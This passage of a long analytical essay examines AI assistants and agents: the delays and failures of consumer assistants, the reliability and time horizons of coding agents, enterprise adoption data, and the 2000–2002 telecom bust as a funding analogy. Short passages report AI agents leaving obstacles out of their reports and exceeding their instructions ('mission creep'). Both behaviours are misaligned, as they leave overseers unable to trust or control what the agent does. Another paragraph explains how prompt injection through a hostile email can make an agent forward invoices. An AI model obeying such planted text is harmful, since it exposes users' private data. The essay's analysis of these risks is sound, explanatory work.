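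Siri AI worked only in English until Apple added five languages in October. It needs an iPhone 15 Pro or later, and it is not available in China or on iPhones and iPads in the European Union. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blames EU regulators for rejecting its proposals for supporting rival assistants. Engadget found in early testing that Siri AI could answer complex questions (*iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14*, 2026). Apple therefore delivered most of what it had shown, but about two years after the advertising began.

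### Why general assistants lose their users

Waymo can keep its cars out of cities it has not mapped, and Google could limit Duplex to restaurants. The maker of a general assistant cannot limit its product in this way, because it has invited people to ask for anything. Users cannot tell in advance which requests will work, so they discover the limits when a request fails.

Users can lose patience with an assistant that usually works. If it succeeds 80% of the time, someone who makes 20 requests has a 79% chance of at least three failures. At 99% reliability, the chance is about 0.1%.

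A slow assistant has to be even more reliable, since the user nearly always has a phone that can do the same job. Suppose a task takes 30 seconds by hand, and a failed request takes 20 seconds to notice and undo before the user starts again by hand. If the assistant takes 10 seconds, it saves time on average only when it succeeds more than 60% of the time. If it takes 25 seconds, it has to succeed more than 90% of the time. These figures are invented, but they suggest why the AI Pin's slowness and wrong answers were worse together than either would have been alone.

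ChatGPT also accepts almost any request, but hundreds of millions of people kept using it, partly because they can usually check its answers. An assistant that orders food or sends a message has to get the details right before it acts, and it depends on other companies' apps. Assistants are hardest to build when they have to both accept any request and act on it. Companies that sell agents for paid work also face this difficulty, but their customers can choose which tasks to give the agents.

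### What investors did next

Facebook, Google and Apple paid for their assistants with profits from other products, so none of the companies depended on investors' confidence in them. Facebook's total spending on research and development rose from $7.8 billion in 2017 to $10.3 billion in 2018, the year it closed its assistant, M.

Humane did depend on outside investors, but its failure did not stop other companies from buying makers of AI devices. In May 2025, three months after the sale to HP, OpenAI agreed to buy io, a device company co-founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive, in a share deal worth about $6.5 billion. That was 56 times what HP had paid for Humane's assets, although io had no product on sale. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been one of Humane's largest investors, so he almost certainly knew about its failure. Amazon and Meta also bought makers of wearable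 AI devices later that year. These buyers were rich companies that wanted skilled staff, so the deals do not show that an unknown start-up could still raise money for an AI pin.

Any effect of these withdrawals and delays on total AI funding would have been hard to see. The $230 million Humane raised equaled about 0.15% of the world's private investment in AI in 2024, and that investment more than doubled in 2025, when Humane closed and Apple announced its delay.

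Apple's delay of its new Siri is a larger test of whether such gaps reduce funding. Apple's shares fell 1.2% when it presented no new Siri at its June 2025 conference, according to Bernstein Litowitz, a law firm that represents shareholders. Apple then used Google's Gemini models in training Siri AI, and Bloomberg reported that it planned to pay Google about $1 billion a year. Apple's failure to build the assistant itself thus became revenue for another AI developer. Investors could treat the delay as Apple's own problem because Google and OpenAI already had assistants that people used. If all three companies had stalled at once, Apple would have had no better developer to pay.

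## Agents for office work and programming

Businesses can choose which tasks to give an agent, and programmers have handed over much of their work. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Businesses have tried similar models on spreadsheets, contracts and customer records, with mixed results. Two widely quoted figures from 2025 suggest that many of these projects fail.

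### The agent's loop

An agent works in a loop. Software around the language model gives it a task and a list of tools. The model reads what it needs, such as a file or an error message, plans a next step and issues a command. The software carries out the command and returns the result, which the model checks against the goal. The loop repeats until the model marks the task as finished or the agent reaches a limit on time or money.

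Programming suits this loop because programmers already had good ways to check and undo work. They write *tests*, short programs that run the code and compare its output with the right answer. They also keep every earlier version of the code, so they can reverse a bad change in seconds. If an agent has a 50% chance of fixing a bug on each independent attempt, and tests reliably expose failures, it will fix the bug within five attempts 97% of the time. Without tests, it would have no reason to try again after its first attempt and would fix the bug half the time.

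Automatic checking also helps developers train the models. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many problems, and the developer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. This is much easier when a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that recent progress sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where such checks are possible, and warns that other work may not have gained as much. Even Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls the programming agent Claude Code "a real advance", though he gives much of the credit to the conventional tools around the model, such as those that run and verify its code.

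Most office work has no equivalent of a software test, so no automatic check flags a budget memo that leaves out the figure the finance director wanted. Nobody can unsend an email to a customer. An office agent also needs to know things colleagues have never written down, such as which of two spreadsheets is current.

Tests do not catch everything in programming either. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, reported in March 2026 that maintainers of several open-source projects would have rejected about half of the agent-written changes that passed the automated tests. The rejected code was badly written, broke something else or did not fit the rest of the project.

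### Devin, from demonstration to product

Cognition, a small start-up, launched Devin in March 2024 as "the first AI software engineer". On SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports in open-source projects, Devin fixed 79 of 570 problems, or 13.9%. The best earlier model had fixed about 2% without help in finding the right files. Cognition also released a video of Devin completing a paid job from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers.

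Devin had done some real programming, but not the advertised job. Carl Brown, a software engineer who examined the video that April, found that the customer had asked for instructions for running an existing program on a rented server. He also found that some of the bugs Devin fixed were in code it had written itself.

Devin went on sale in December 2024 for $500 a month. In January 2025, three researchers at Answer.AI, a small research company, described a month of using it. Devin completed 3 of 20 tasks and failed 14, and the other 3 were inconclusive. Because the sample was so small, the true success rate could have been anywhere from about 3% to 38%. The researchers were more troubled that they could not predict which tasks would work, because tasks similar to earlier successes also failed. Devin once spent more than a day attempting something that a hosting service did not support, and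 invented features of the service along the way.

Investors still raised their valuation of Cognition from about $2 billion in April 2024, the month of Brown's criticism, to $10.2 billion in September 2025. Cognition said that Devin's annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) had risen from $1 million in September 2024 to $73 million in June 2025. Devin's price had dropped to $20 a month for light use, and the underlying models had become much better. A robotaxi company in 2016 had to wait years for comparable improvements and could not collect fares in the meantime.

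### How long a task an agent can finish

METR's main measure of agents is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes at a given success rate. In the method described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time, and the 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon therefore measures the difficulty of tasks, which agents usually finish several times faster than people do.

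In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour on an easier set of tasks in March 2025.

These horizons are for 50% success, and customers will seldom accept a product that fails half the time. Marcus objects that a graph based on 50% success does not address reliable performance at all. The horizon at 80% is much shorter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 4 hours 49 minutes for that model at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. Claude Mythos Preview, released in early 2026, had a horizon of about 16 hours at 50%, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts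 in AI are Wrong* gives 4 hours at 80%.

METR's curve makes it possible to estimate the horizon at other success rates. Let *p* be the chance of success on a task of length *t*, and *h* the 50% horizon. The odds of success are then

*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*h* / *t*)ᵇ

where *b* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The figures for Mythos Preview imply a *b* of about 1, and those for Opus 4.5 about 0.58. The table applies both values to a 27-hour horizon.

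| Success rate required | Task length, *b* = 1 | Task length, *b* = 0.58 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 7 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 90% | 3 hours | 38 minutes |
| 95% | 1.4 hours | 11 minutes |
| 99% | 16 minutes | 38 seconds |

The lower rows are extrapolations. METR publishes no 99% horizon because estimating one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. The right-hand column is probably too pessimistic. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which makes the 80% horizon too short and the 50% horizon too long.

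The rate of improvement is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons at every success rate keep doubling every 3.6 months, agents would reach 99% success on eight-hour tasks in about a year and a half on the more favourable curve and about three years on the other. Investors in self-driving cars had to wait much longer and had no comparable trend to go by.

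An average success rate can also understate how useful an agent is for repeated work. An agent using GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, was tested on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeded on a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that does the same job every day can run a pilot to find out whether the agent reliably completes it. A company whose jobs keep changing can't tell beforehand which ones the agent will complete, which was the problem Answer.AI had with Devin.

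METR's tasks are also more self-contained than most paid work and have clearer criteria for success. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check. The November update therefore added work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

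### Twice the code, but not twice the software

Early evidence that agents made programmers faster was weak. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since. When METR tried to repeat the trial, many developers did not want to work without AI, which made a fair comparison difficult.

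*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. The number of *pull requests* (proposed code changes) per developer doubled. The share that the firm later reversed did not rise, so the extra changes were probably not careless. But developers may have met the target partly by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, and a change that is never reversed can still be worth little to customers.

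In September 2026, MIT Sloan reported a finding by the researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. Coding activity can rise much more than releases because making a release also involves deciding what to build, reviewing changes and dealing with users. Suppose programmers write code 2.8 times as fast and do everything else at the old speed. Releases would rise by 30% if writing code had taken about 36% of the total time, and in that case even instant coding would raise them by only 56%.

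By Anthropic's own figures, its engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR, which spent over two months examining the company's internal data, treated those polls as very weak evidence. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot verify much of this.

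A doubling is still a very large gain for a company that spends billions of dollars on research. Customers who compare the cost of programming agents with a 30% increase in releases might well renew, though those who hoped for 45 times as much software would be disappointed.

### Tests on office and research work

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on work its own staff do. No model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing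 a data centre. Epoch is a small organisation with unusual work and high standards, so other employers might be easier to satisfy.

OpenAI has measured its agents on a much larger body of real work, its own AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents working alone completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely with the kind of work. The first, fifth and sixth rows below are specific tasks. The others are broad categories for August to October, as listed in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026).

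| Work | Estimated success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% |

Programming comes last here and communication near the top, which is some evidence against the idea that agents are good at code and bad at office work. The difficulty of the job matters as well as its type. Code that serves millions of users has to be fast and stable under heavy load, and a quick test may not expose a weakness. A message to colleagues is easier to write adequately, and its readers can ask about anything unclear. TechRadar notes that work that looks finished can still need substantial correction, so these agents often need close supervision.

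Naam uses such company data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the difference arises because METR times people who are new to each project, and Naam says a specialist might work up to ten times faster. That would still leave a gap of three or four times, which the messiness of real work could explain. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, but OpenAI's success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled in seven months, so agents are improving quickly at real work too.

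AI models get middling scores on benchmarks of ordinary business tasks. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9%, Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% and GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. On OSWorld 2.0, where a model operates a computer through its screen, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes a task. Its predecessor scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

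A financial analysis benchmark uses the stricter kind of scoring that Wan and colleagues used for web services. Models have to find the right figures in real spreadsheets and reports, such as one state's spending on medical transport. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). It failed at least once on each of the other 37.5%, so an analyst who ran it once on those questions could get a wrong answer with no sign that it was wrong.

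Test results also conflict about which model is best. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks in fields such as finance, law and chip design, though they thought it was bad at software engineering. Epoch's staff had put Astra 17 points behind Fable. A company choosing an agent therefore learns little from rankings and has to pay for a pilot on its own work.

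### Whether 95% of company projects fail

In August 2025 newspapers around the world reported that 95% of companies' generative AI projects brought no return. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by researchers at NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that develops infrastructure for AI agents. Between January and June 2025 they reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and collected 153 survey responses from senior managers at four industry conferences.

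The researchers counted a project as successful if it had gone beyond the pilot stage and, six months after the pilot, showed a measurable effect on performance or profit. This test is demanding because a tool that saves each employee an hour a week may never show up in the accounts, and six months is a short time for a large company to change how it works. The researchers called their figures "directionally accurate" and noted that they were based on interviews instead of company accounts.

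The headline also didn't make clear that the 95% was a share of all organisations, most of which had never run a pilot. For AI tools built for a specific task, 60% of organisations had investigated one, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had put one into productive use. One in four pilots therefore succeeded. For general chatbots such as ChatGPT, 50% had run a pilot and 40% had gone on to use them, a success rate of four in five. If the 5% came from the 52 organisations covered by interviews, it represented about three of them.

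Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton School, was among those who complained that the published data did not support the headline. Others pointed out that NANDA had an interest in the report's recommendation to buy agents that remember and learn. In a survey of about 800 business leaders that Wharton published that October, roughly three quarters reported a positive return on generative AI. They were judging their own decisions, so their answers are probably too optimistic.

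NANDA's data come from the first half of 2025, when METR's 50% horizon was an hour or two, so they are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. But investors do react to such news. On 19 August 2025, as the figure spread, Nvidia's shares fell 3.5% and those of the software company Palantir fell more than 9%. The report was not the only cause, since OpenAI's chief executive had compared the market to a bubble a few days before. Private investment in AI still more than doubled that year.

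### Gartner's forecast of cancellations

The research firm Gartner predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or inadequate control of risks. It thought most projects were early experiments driven by hype. It also accused vendors of "agent washing", or selling old chatbots and automation software as agents, and estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents really did.

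The deadline for Gartner's forecast is a year away, and nobody publishes a count of cancelled projects. Cancellation at the forecast rate would not be unusual, however. Companies run pilots partly to find out what to cancel, and an S&P Global Market Intelligence survey of more than 1,000 companies, conducted a few months before the forecast, found that the average company dropped 46% of its AI trials before putting them into use. Gartner could therefore be right even if agents do no worse than earlier AI projects.

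A survey of 3,235 business and technology leaders, published by the consulting firm Deloitte in January 2026, suggests slow progress. Only a quarter had moved 40% or more of their AI pilots into regular use. About 23% said their companies used agents at least moderately, while 74% expected to within two years. Only 21% had a mature system for supervising agents. The answers date from late summer 2025, several generations of models ago, so they are better evidence of how companies adopt agents than of what agents can now do.

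*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan and colleagues, December 2025) studied agents that people already relied on, using a survey of 306 practitioners and 20 detailed case studies. In 68% of cases the agent took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74% of teams relied mainly on people to judge its work. The builders deliberately kept tasks short, which leaves fewer steps where an error can occur. These companies closed much of the gap between demonstration and product by having their agents do less, as Google did when it limited Duplex to restaurant bookings.

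### Why companies do not leave agents alone

Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued in May 2026 that a new record for autonomy would not by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. One reason is that checking an agent's work uses up part of the time it saves. If a task takes a person *T* minutes, the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and the person redoes every failure from the start, the agent saves *pT* minutes on average, so checking has to take less time than that. For a three-hour task at OpenAI's rate of 46%, the limit is 83 minutes. At 25% it is 45 minutes, and an engineer could easily spend that long reading unfamiliar code.

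Companies could skip checking an agent's work, but errors would then do damage before anyone noticed. If each success saves one hour and each undetected error takes ten hours to fix, an unattended agent has to succeed more than 91% of the time to save time overall. If each error takes a hundred hours to fix, the agent has to succeed more than 99% of the time. Programmers can often undo an error quickly by restoring an earlier version, but an accountant can't do that after filing the wrong figures with a tax authority.

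Checking is harder when the agent leaves out what went wrong. In two of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra failed more often than the previous model to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. A manager may then receive a report that looks complete but rests on a guess. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, substantially reduce these omissions. The Rundown AI notes a related weakness in OpenAI's September report, whose figures left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. In that report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

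An agent may also do more than its user asked. Zvi writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, and that "mission creep" is common. He often criticizes AI companies, but he also found that most of the feedback from other users was negative. In 2026 OpenAI's agents went beyond their instructions in a series of incidents. After the most serious one, OpenAI paused part of its training while it tightened its controls.

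Outsiders can also manipulate an agent through *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email telling it to forward the latest invoices to a certain address. A language model receives its user's request and the email as one stream of text, so it can follow the attacker's instructions as if they came from the user. The programmer Simon Willison has warned that the danger is greatest when an agent can read private data, read material from strangers and send information out. A programming agent can do much of its work in an isolated copy of the code, without real passwords or customer data, but an agent that answers a company's email needs all three abilities.

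The company using an agent usually has to pay for its mistakes. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 after a chatbot on its website gave him wrong advice about a discounted fare. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Software repeats its faults, which is also what radiology's insurers fear. Giving the same wrong answer to 10,000 customers could cost a company more than C$8 million.

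These problems limit what companies can save on wages, but they do not prevent sales. A programmer who reviews every change can still find an agent worth its price. Infobae reports that even Anthropic's researchers use their models mainly as assistants, not replacements.

### What customers pay

Revenue from programming agents grew very fast despite these limits. The figures below are annualised, so they will match a full year's revenue only if customers keep paying at the latest rate.

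| Product | Main use | Annualised revenue | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Programming | Over $2.5 billion | February 2026 |
| Cursor (Anysphere) | Programming | About $2 billion | February 2026 |
| Agentforce (Salesforce) | Customer service and sales | About $800 million | January 2026 |

Claude Code had reached $1 billion only in late 2025, about six months after its general release. Adding the first two rows would count some money twice, because Anysphere pays Anthropic and other developers for the models behind Cursor. Agentforce's revenue was about 2% of Salesforce's total sales. Salesforce sells it largely to existing customers, who may accept it as part of a bigger contract.

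Office software also earns more from assistants than from agents. By January 2026, Microsoft had sold 15 million seats of 365 Copilot, enough for about 3% of its 450 million business users. At the list price of $30 per seat a month, those seats would bring in $5.4 billion a year, more than Claude Code and Cursor combined. Large customers usually get a discount, however. Copilot mostly answers questions and drafts text for a person to check, so this revenue does not depend on agents working alone.

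The heaviest users value programming agents highly. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026 at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. The median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best programming agents for three months. OpenAI pays much less than list price for its own models, and its researchers work in the field where agents help most, so few other companies would spend at this rate.

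These sales matter more to the funding argument than the success rates do. Argo had no revenue from a car that was right 99% of the time, because nobody could easily undo its mistakes. Anthropic and Anysphere can sell an agent that fails often, as long as their customers have tests, earlier versions and enough time to review the work. Their revenue is more exposed to competition, because a customer who checks every result anyway can switch to a cheaper agent with little risk. OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20% below its predecessor in November 2026, according to IBTimes UK.

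## The fibre-optic network bust of 2000 to 2002

A funding downturn can occur without a gap between demonstrations and deployed products. The American telecommunications industry had a working product and fast-growing sales in 2000, as programming agents do now, and still lost its funding. Optical fibre worked as its makers had promised, and internet traffic was doubling every year, but *carriers*, the companies that run telephone and data networks, had built far more capacity than they could sell, largely with borrowed money.

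Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, date the boom from 1997, after changes in technology and regulation had transformed the industry. Carriers spent roughly $500 billion on networks in the late 1990s, according to The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check*. Telecommunications employment grew by 36% between January 1996 and March 2001 (Carbone, 2006, *Cutting the cord*). A telecommunications consultant told Gerena that companies in Washington, D.C., were laying fibre beside fibre that another company had laid the month before. The city's mayor eventually paused the digging.

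### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

In 1998 the US Commerce Department reported that internet traffic "doubles every 100 days", which would be more than twelvefold growth in a year. Neowin's *Wildly optimistic data drove telecoms to build fiber glut* ranks this claim among the most damaging of the boom. In late 2000 James Crowe, the head of the carrier Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months. He took this as proof that the country's fibre could not meet demand in the next few years.

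In *Internet growth*, Andrew Odlyzko, then a researcher at AT&T, tested the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. The main US internet links carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. At that rate of doubling, traffic would have grown nearly 17 million times in six years, and each of 500 million users would have been receiving about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most people had modems that could receive at most 28,000 bits per second and used them for less than an hour a day. Traffic in December 2000 was probably between 20,000 and 35,000 terabytes, roughly a ten-thousandth of what the claim implied.

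Internet traffic did double every three or four months during 1995 and 1996, but by 1997 it was back to doubling about once a year. Odlyzko admitted that much of his evidence was circumstantial, because most internet providers kept their traffic figures private. One consulting firm thought traffic was tripling each year. But Odlyzko had good data from a Swiss academic network's link to the United States, where traffic grew by 88% a year between 1996 and 2001. When the network tripled the link's capacity in December 1998, traffic rose only briefly above its usual trend, which suggests that a shortage of capacity had not been holding users back.

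The error may have begun with a confusion between traffic and capacity. In a 2010 message, *off-topic*, Odlyzko explained that executives at UUNET, an internet provider owned by the carrier WorldCom, mostly meant their own network's capacity when they spoke of doubling every 100 days. A company can double its capacity by buying equipment, whether or not anyone uses it.

Planners also applied the internet's growth rate to the whole network, although the internet made up only a tenth of it. The first two columns of figures below come from Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash*, and the last column is a projection from them.

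| Use of US long-distance networks | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Annual growth | Size at end of 2001 (1997 total = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| Companies' private data lines | 45% | 40% | 173 |
| Voice calls | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| Total | 100% | | 399 |

The total grows fourfold, which matches Odlyzko's estimate of the growth in demand. If internet traffic had doubled every 100 days, the total would have grown about 2,500-fold. A carrier that believed traffic was growing that fast could therefore expand enormously and still think it was being cautious.

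### Capacity grew 500-fold

Over the same four years, carriers increased their miles of long-distance fibre fivefold. Engineers also learned to send many colours of light through one fibre, each carrying separate data, which raised the capacity of a fibre about a hundredfold. Together, these changes raised potential capacity about 500-fold, while demand rose fourfold. Better optics made the glut much worse, because a carrier could expand by changing the equipment at the ends of an existing cable.

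By 2001 carriers were using only a low single-digit percentage of the fibre in the United States. The research firm TeleGeography put the share at 2.7% in 2002. That figure somewhat exaggerates the waste, because digging a trench costs much more than adding spare fibre to it, so a sensible carrier would have laid more than it immediately needed.

With so much unused capacity, carriers competed on price, and bandwidth prices fell by an average of 65% a year for two years. A carrier that doubled its traffic each year would have collected 70% of its original revenue after one year and 49% after two. If it had started with $100 million in annual revenue and owed $60 million a year in interest (invented figures), it could no longer have paid its lenders, even though its customers were using four times as much capacity.

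Global Crossing, which built undersea cables, correctly forecast that demand would double each year, but this did not protect it from competitors. According to Odlyzko's contribution to *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, a 2023 discussion among network engineers, the company assumed that rivals would struggle to obtain the special fibre, cable-laying ships and permits. The rivals, encouraged by the exaggerated forecasts, obtained all three. Global Crossing also expanded into networks on land. It filed for bankruptcy in January 2002.

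### Suppliers that lent to their customers

Equipment makers helped new carriers expand by lending them money to buy equipment, a practice called *vendor financing*. The maker recorded a sale immediately but might wait years for the cash. Lucent, the largest maker, had $7.2 billion of these commitments in March 2000, about 19% of its fiscal 1999 sales, according to *CFO*. InternetNews' *Lucent Still Sees Light At End Of Tunnel* puts the total credit Lucent extended at $8.1 billion.

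The consulting firm McKinsey estimated that the nine largest equipment makers had $25 billion at risk, as Peterson reports in *Vendor finance the accidental credit investors*. American banks had much larger loan books, but they had to hold capital against losses. Equipment makers had lent to some of the weakest borrowers, and few makers held such capital. At the end of 2000, one customer owed $1.7 billion of the $2.8 billion that Motorola's finance subsidiary managed.

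eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* gives an example of the losses. In 2000 Nortel extended $150 million in credit to NETtel, which went bankrupt that October. The highest bid for NETtel's assets was $21.4 million. Suppose NETtel had spent all the credit on equipment that cost Nortel $90 million to make (an invented figure). Nortel would have recorded a profit of $60 million, but even if it received the whole bid, it would really have lost about $69 million.

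### How the funding stopped

The failures began when many internet start-ups, known as dot-coms, collapsed in 2000. The companies that sold them internet access lost customers and began to fail too, according to the Los Angeles Times (2001). Larger carriers cut their budgets, and unsold routers and switches piled up at the equipment makers (CNN Money, 2001).

Lenders became unwilling to refinance old debts or fund unfinished networks. InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?* reported that telecommunications companies owed $650 billion and had already defaulted on $14 billion of bonds that year. A carrier halfway through building a network was especially vulnerable, because it owed interest on the whole loan but could sell capacity only on the finished part. Metromedia Fiber Network defaulted on an interest payment to Nortel of just $8.1 million, according to IT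 World Canada's *Telecom equipment giants rethink the value of vendor financing model*.

Suppliers then cut their own lending. Nortel reduced its commitments from $4.1 billion to $2.8 billion in the first three months of 2001. On 30 March, Lucent withheld more than $90 million that the carrier Winstar was expecting. Winstar defaulted on several loans, filed for bankruptcy and sued Lucent for $10 billion, as RCR Wireless reported. Lucent replied that Winstar owed it money. In June, the rating agency Standard & Poor's downgraded Lucent's debt to junk, partly because of its customer loans, and Lucent had trouble borrowing as a result.

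### WorldCom's fraud was a separate problem

WorldCom filed for bankruptcy on 21 July 2002 with $107 billion in assets, the largest American bankruptcy up to then (Moses, 2026, *When BIG Went Wrong*). The month before, it had disclosed that it had wrongly recorded $3.8 billion of ordinary costs as capital expenditure, which inflated its reported profits. An ordinary cost of $1 billion reduces that year's profit by the full amount, but the same cost recorded as an investment and spread over ten years reduces the first year's profit by only $100 million. Investigators eventually found about $11 billion of misstated earnings, according to EBSCO's *WorldCom scandal*.

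WorldCom's shares lost most of their value before the company's fraud came to light. They peaked above $60 in 1999 and were down to $15.42 in December 2001, six months before the disclosure. Most of the more than $180 billion in investors' losses that EBSCO attributes to the fall after the disclosure must therefore have come earlier. Winstar and many other carriers had failed before the disclosure too. In *Technobubbles*, Odlyzko (2005) blames the crash on overinvestment based on foolish forecasts of demand, but accepts that fraud helped to inflate the bubble. WorldCom's false profits probably encouraged others to keep investing by making the business look healthier than it was.

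### Who lost money and who used the fibre

Capital spending by American communications companies roughly halved between 2000 and 2003 and stayed below its peak for the rest of the decade. Lucent's revenue fell from $38.3 billion in 1999 to $8.8 billion in 2006, and its workforce from 153,000 to 29,800, according to Lazonick and March's *The Rise and Demise of Lucent Technologies*. Lucent had also spun off some businesses, so lost orders explain only part of the decline.

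Odlyzko found that total revenue from telecommunications services was still rising while investment crashed, because growth in wireless and data made up for falling long-distance voice revenue. But bondholders recovered just over 20% of their money, equipment makers wrote off billions in loans, and shareholders in bankrupt carriers usually lost everything.

Investors who later bought the bankrupt networks cheaply often did very well. The Business Times reports that the fibre eventually filled up and carries today's internet traffic, but Odlyzko thinks much of it never carried any traffic, because better fibre came on the market first. In at least some places, carriers pulled the new fibre through empty pipes left over from the boom, so the digging kept its value even where the original cable did not. Another engineer in the 2023 discussion said that most of the old long-distance fibre should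 still be usable, but nobody there had figures to settle the matter.

### A mathematical model of boom and bust

Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, offer a more general explanation of how a growing market can crash. Their model gives each technology a supply *x*, a demand *y* and an investment *z*, which change at these rates:

- Supply: *bz* − *dx*
- Demand: *ry*(1 − *y*/*u*) − *αxy*
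- Investment: *αxy* − *cz*

Investment creates supply, which wears out over time. Demand grows towards a ceiling, *u*, and falls as supply satisfies it. Sales, *αxy*, attract more investment, which otherwise fades, so with a higher *α*, investors respond more strongly to the same supply and demand. The other letters are fixed rates. In the full model, each of ten technologies is linked to about five others. A technology's ceiling never falls, and it rises when demand for the technologies linked to it is higher than its own, as demand for phones might raise the potential market for batteries.

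The crashes happen because supply lags behind investment. When demand is far below its ceiling, it grows quickly and attracts a burst of investment. The resulting supply keeps arriving after it has met most of the demand. Sales then drop, investment dries up, old supply wears out, demand recovers, and the cycle repeats.

A larger market makes this worse. With the paper's baseline numbers, a single market settles down if *α* is between 0.001 and 0.005 and cycles endlessly if it is higher. The upper limit is inversely proportional to the ceiling, *u*. If the ceiling grows just over fivefold, the limit falls below 0.001, so a market with an *α* of 0.001 starts to cycle even though investors are following the same rule as before. In the network, where ceilings keep rising, the cycles become chaotic. Each boom is generally larger than the last, and demand finally collapses to zero.

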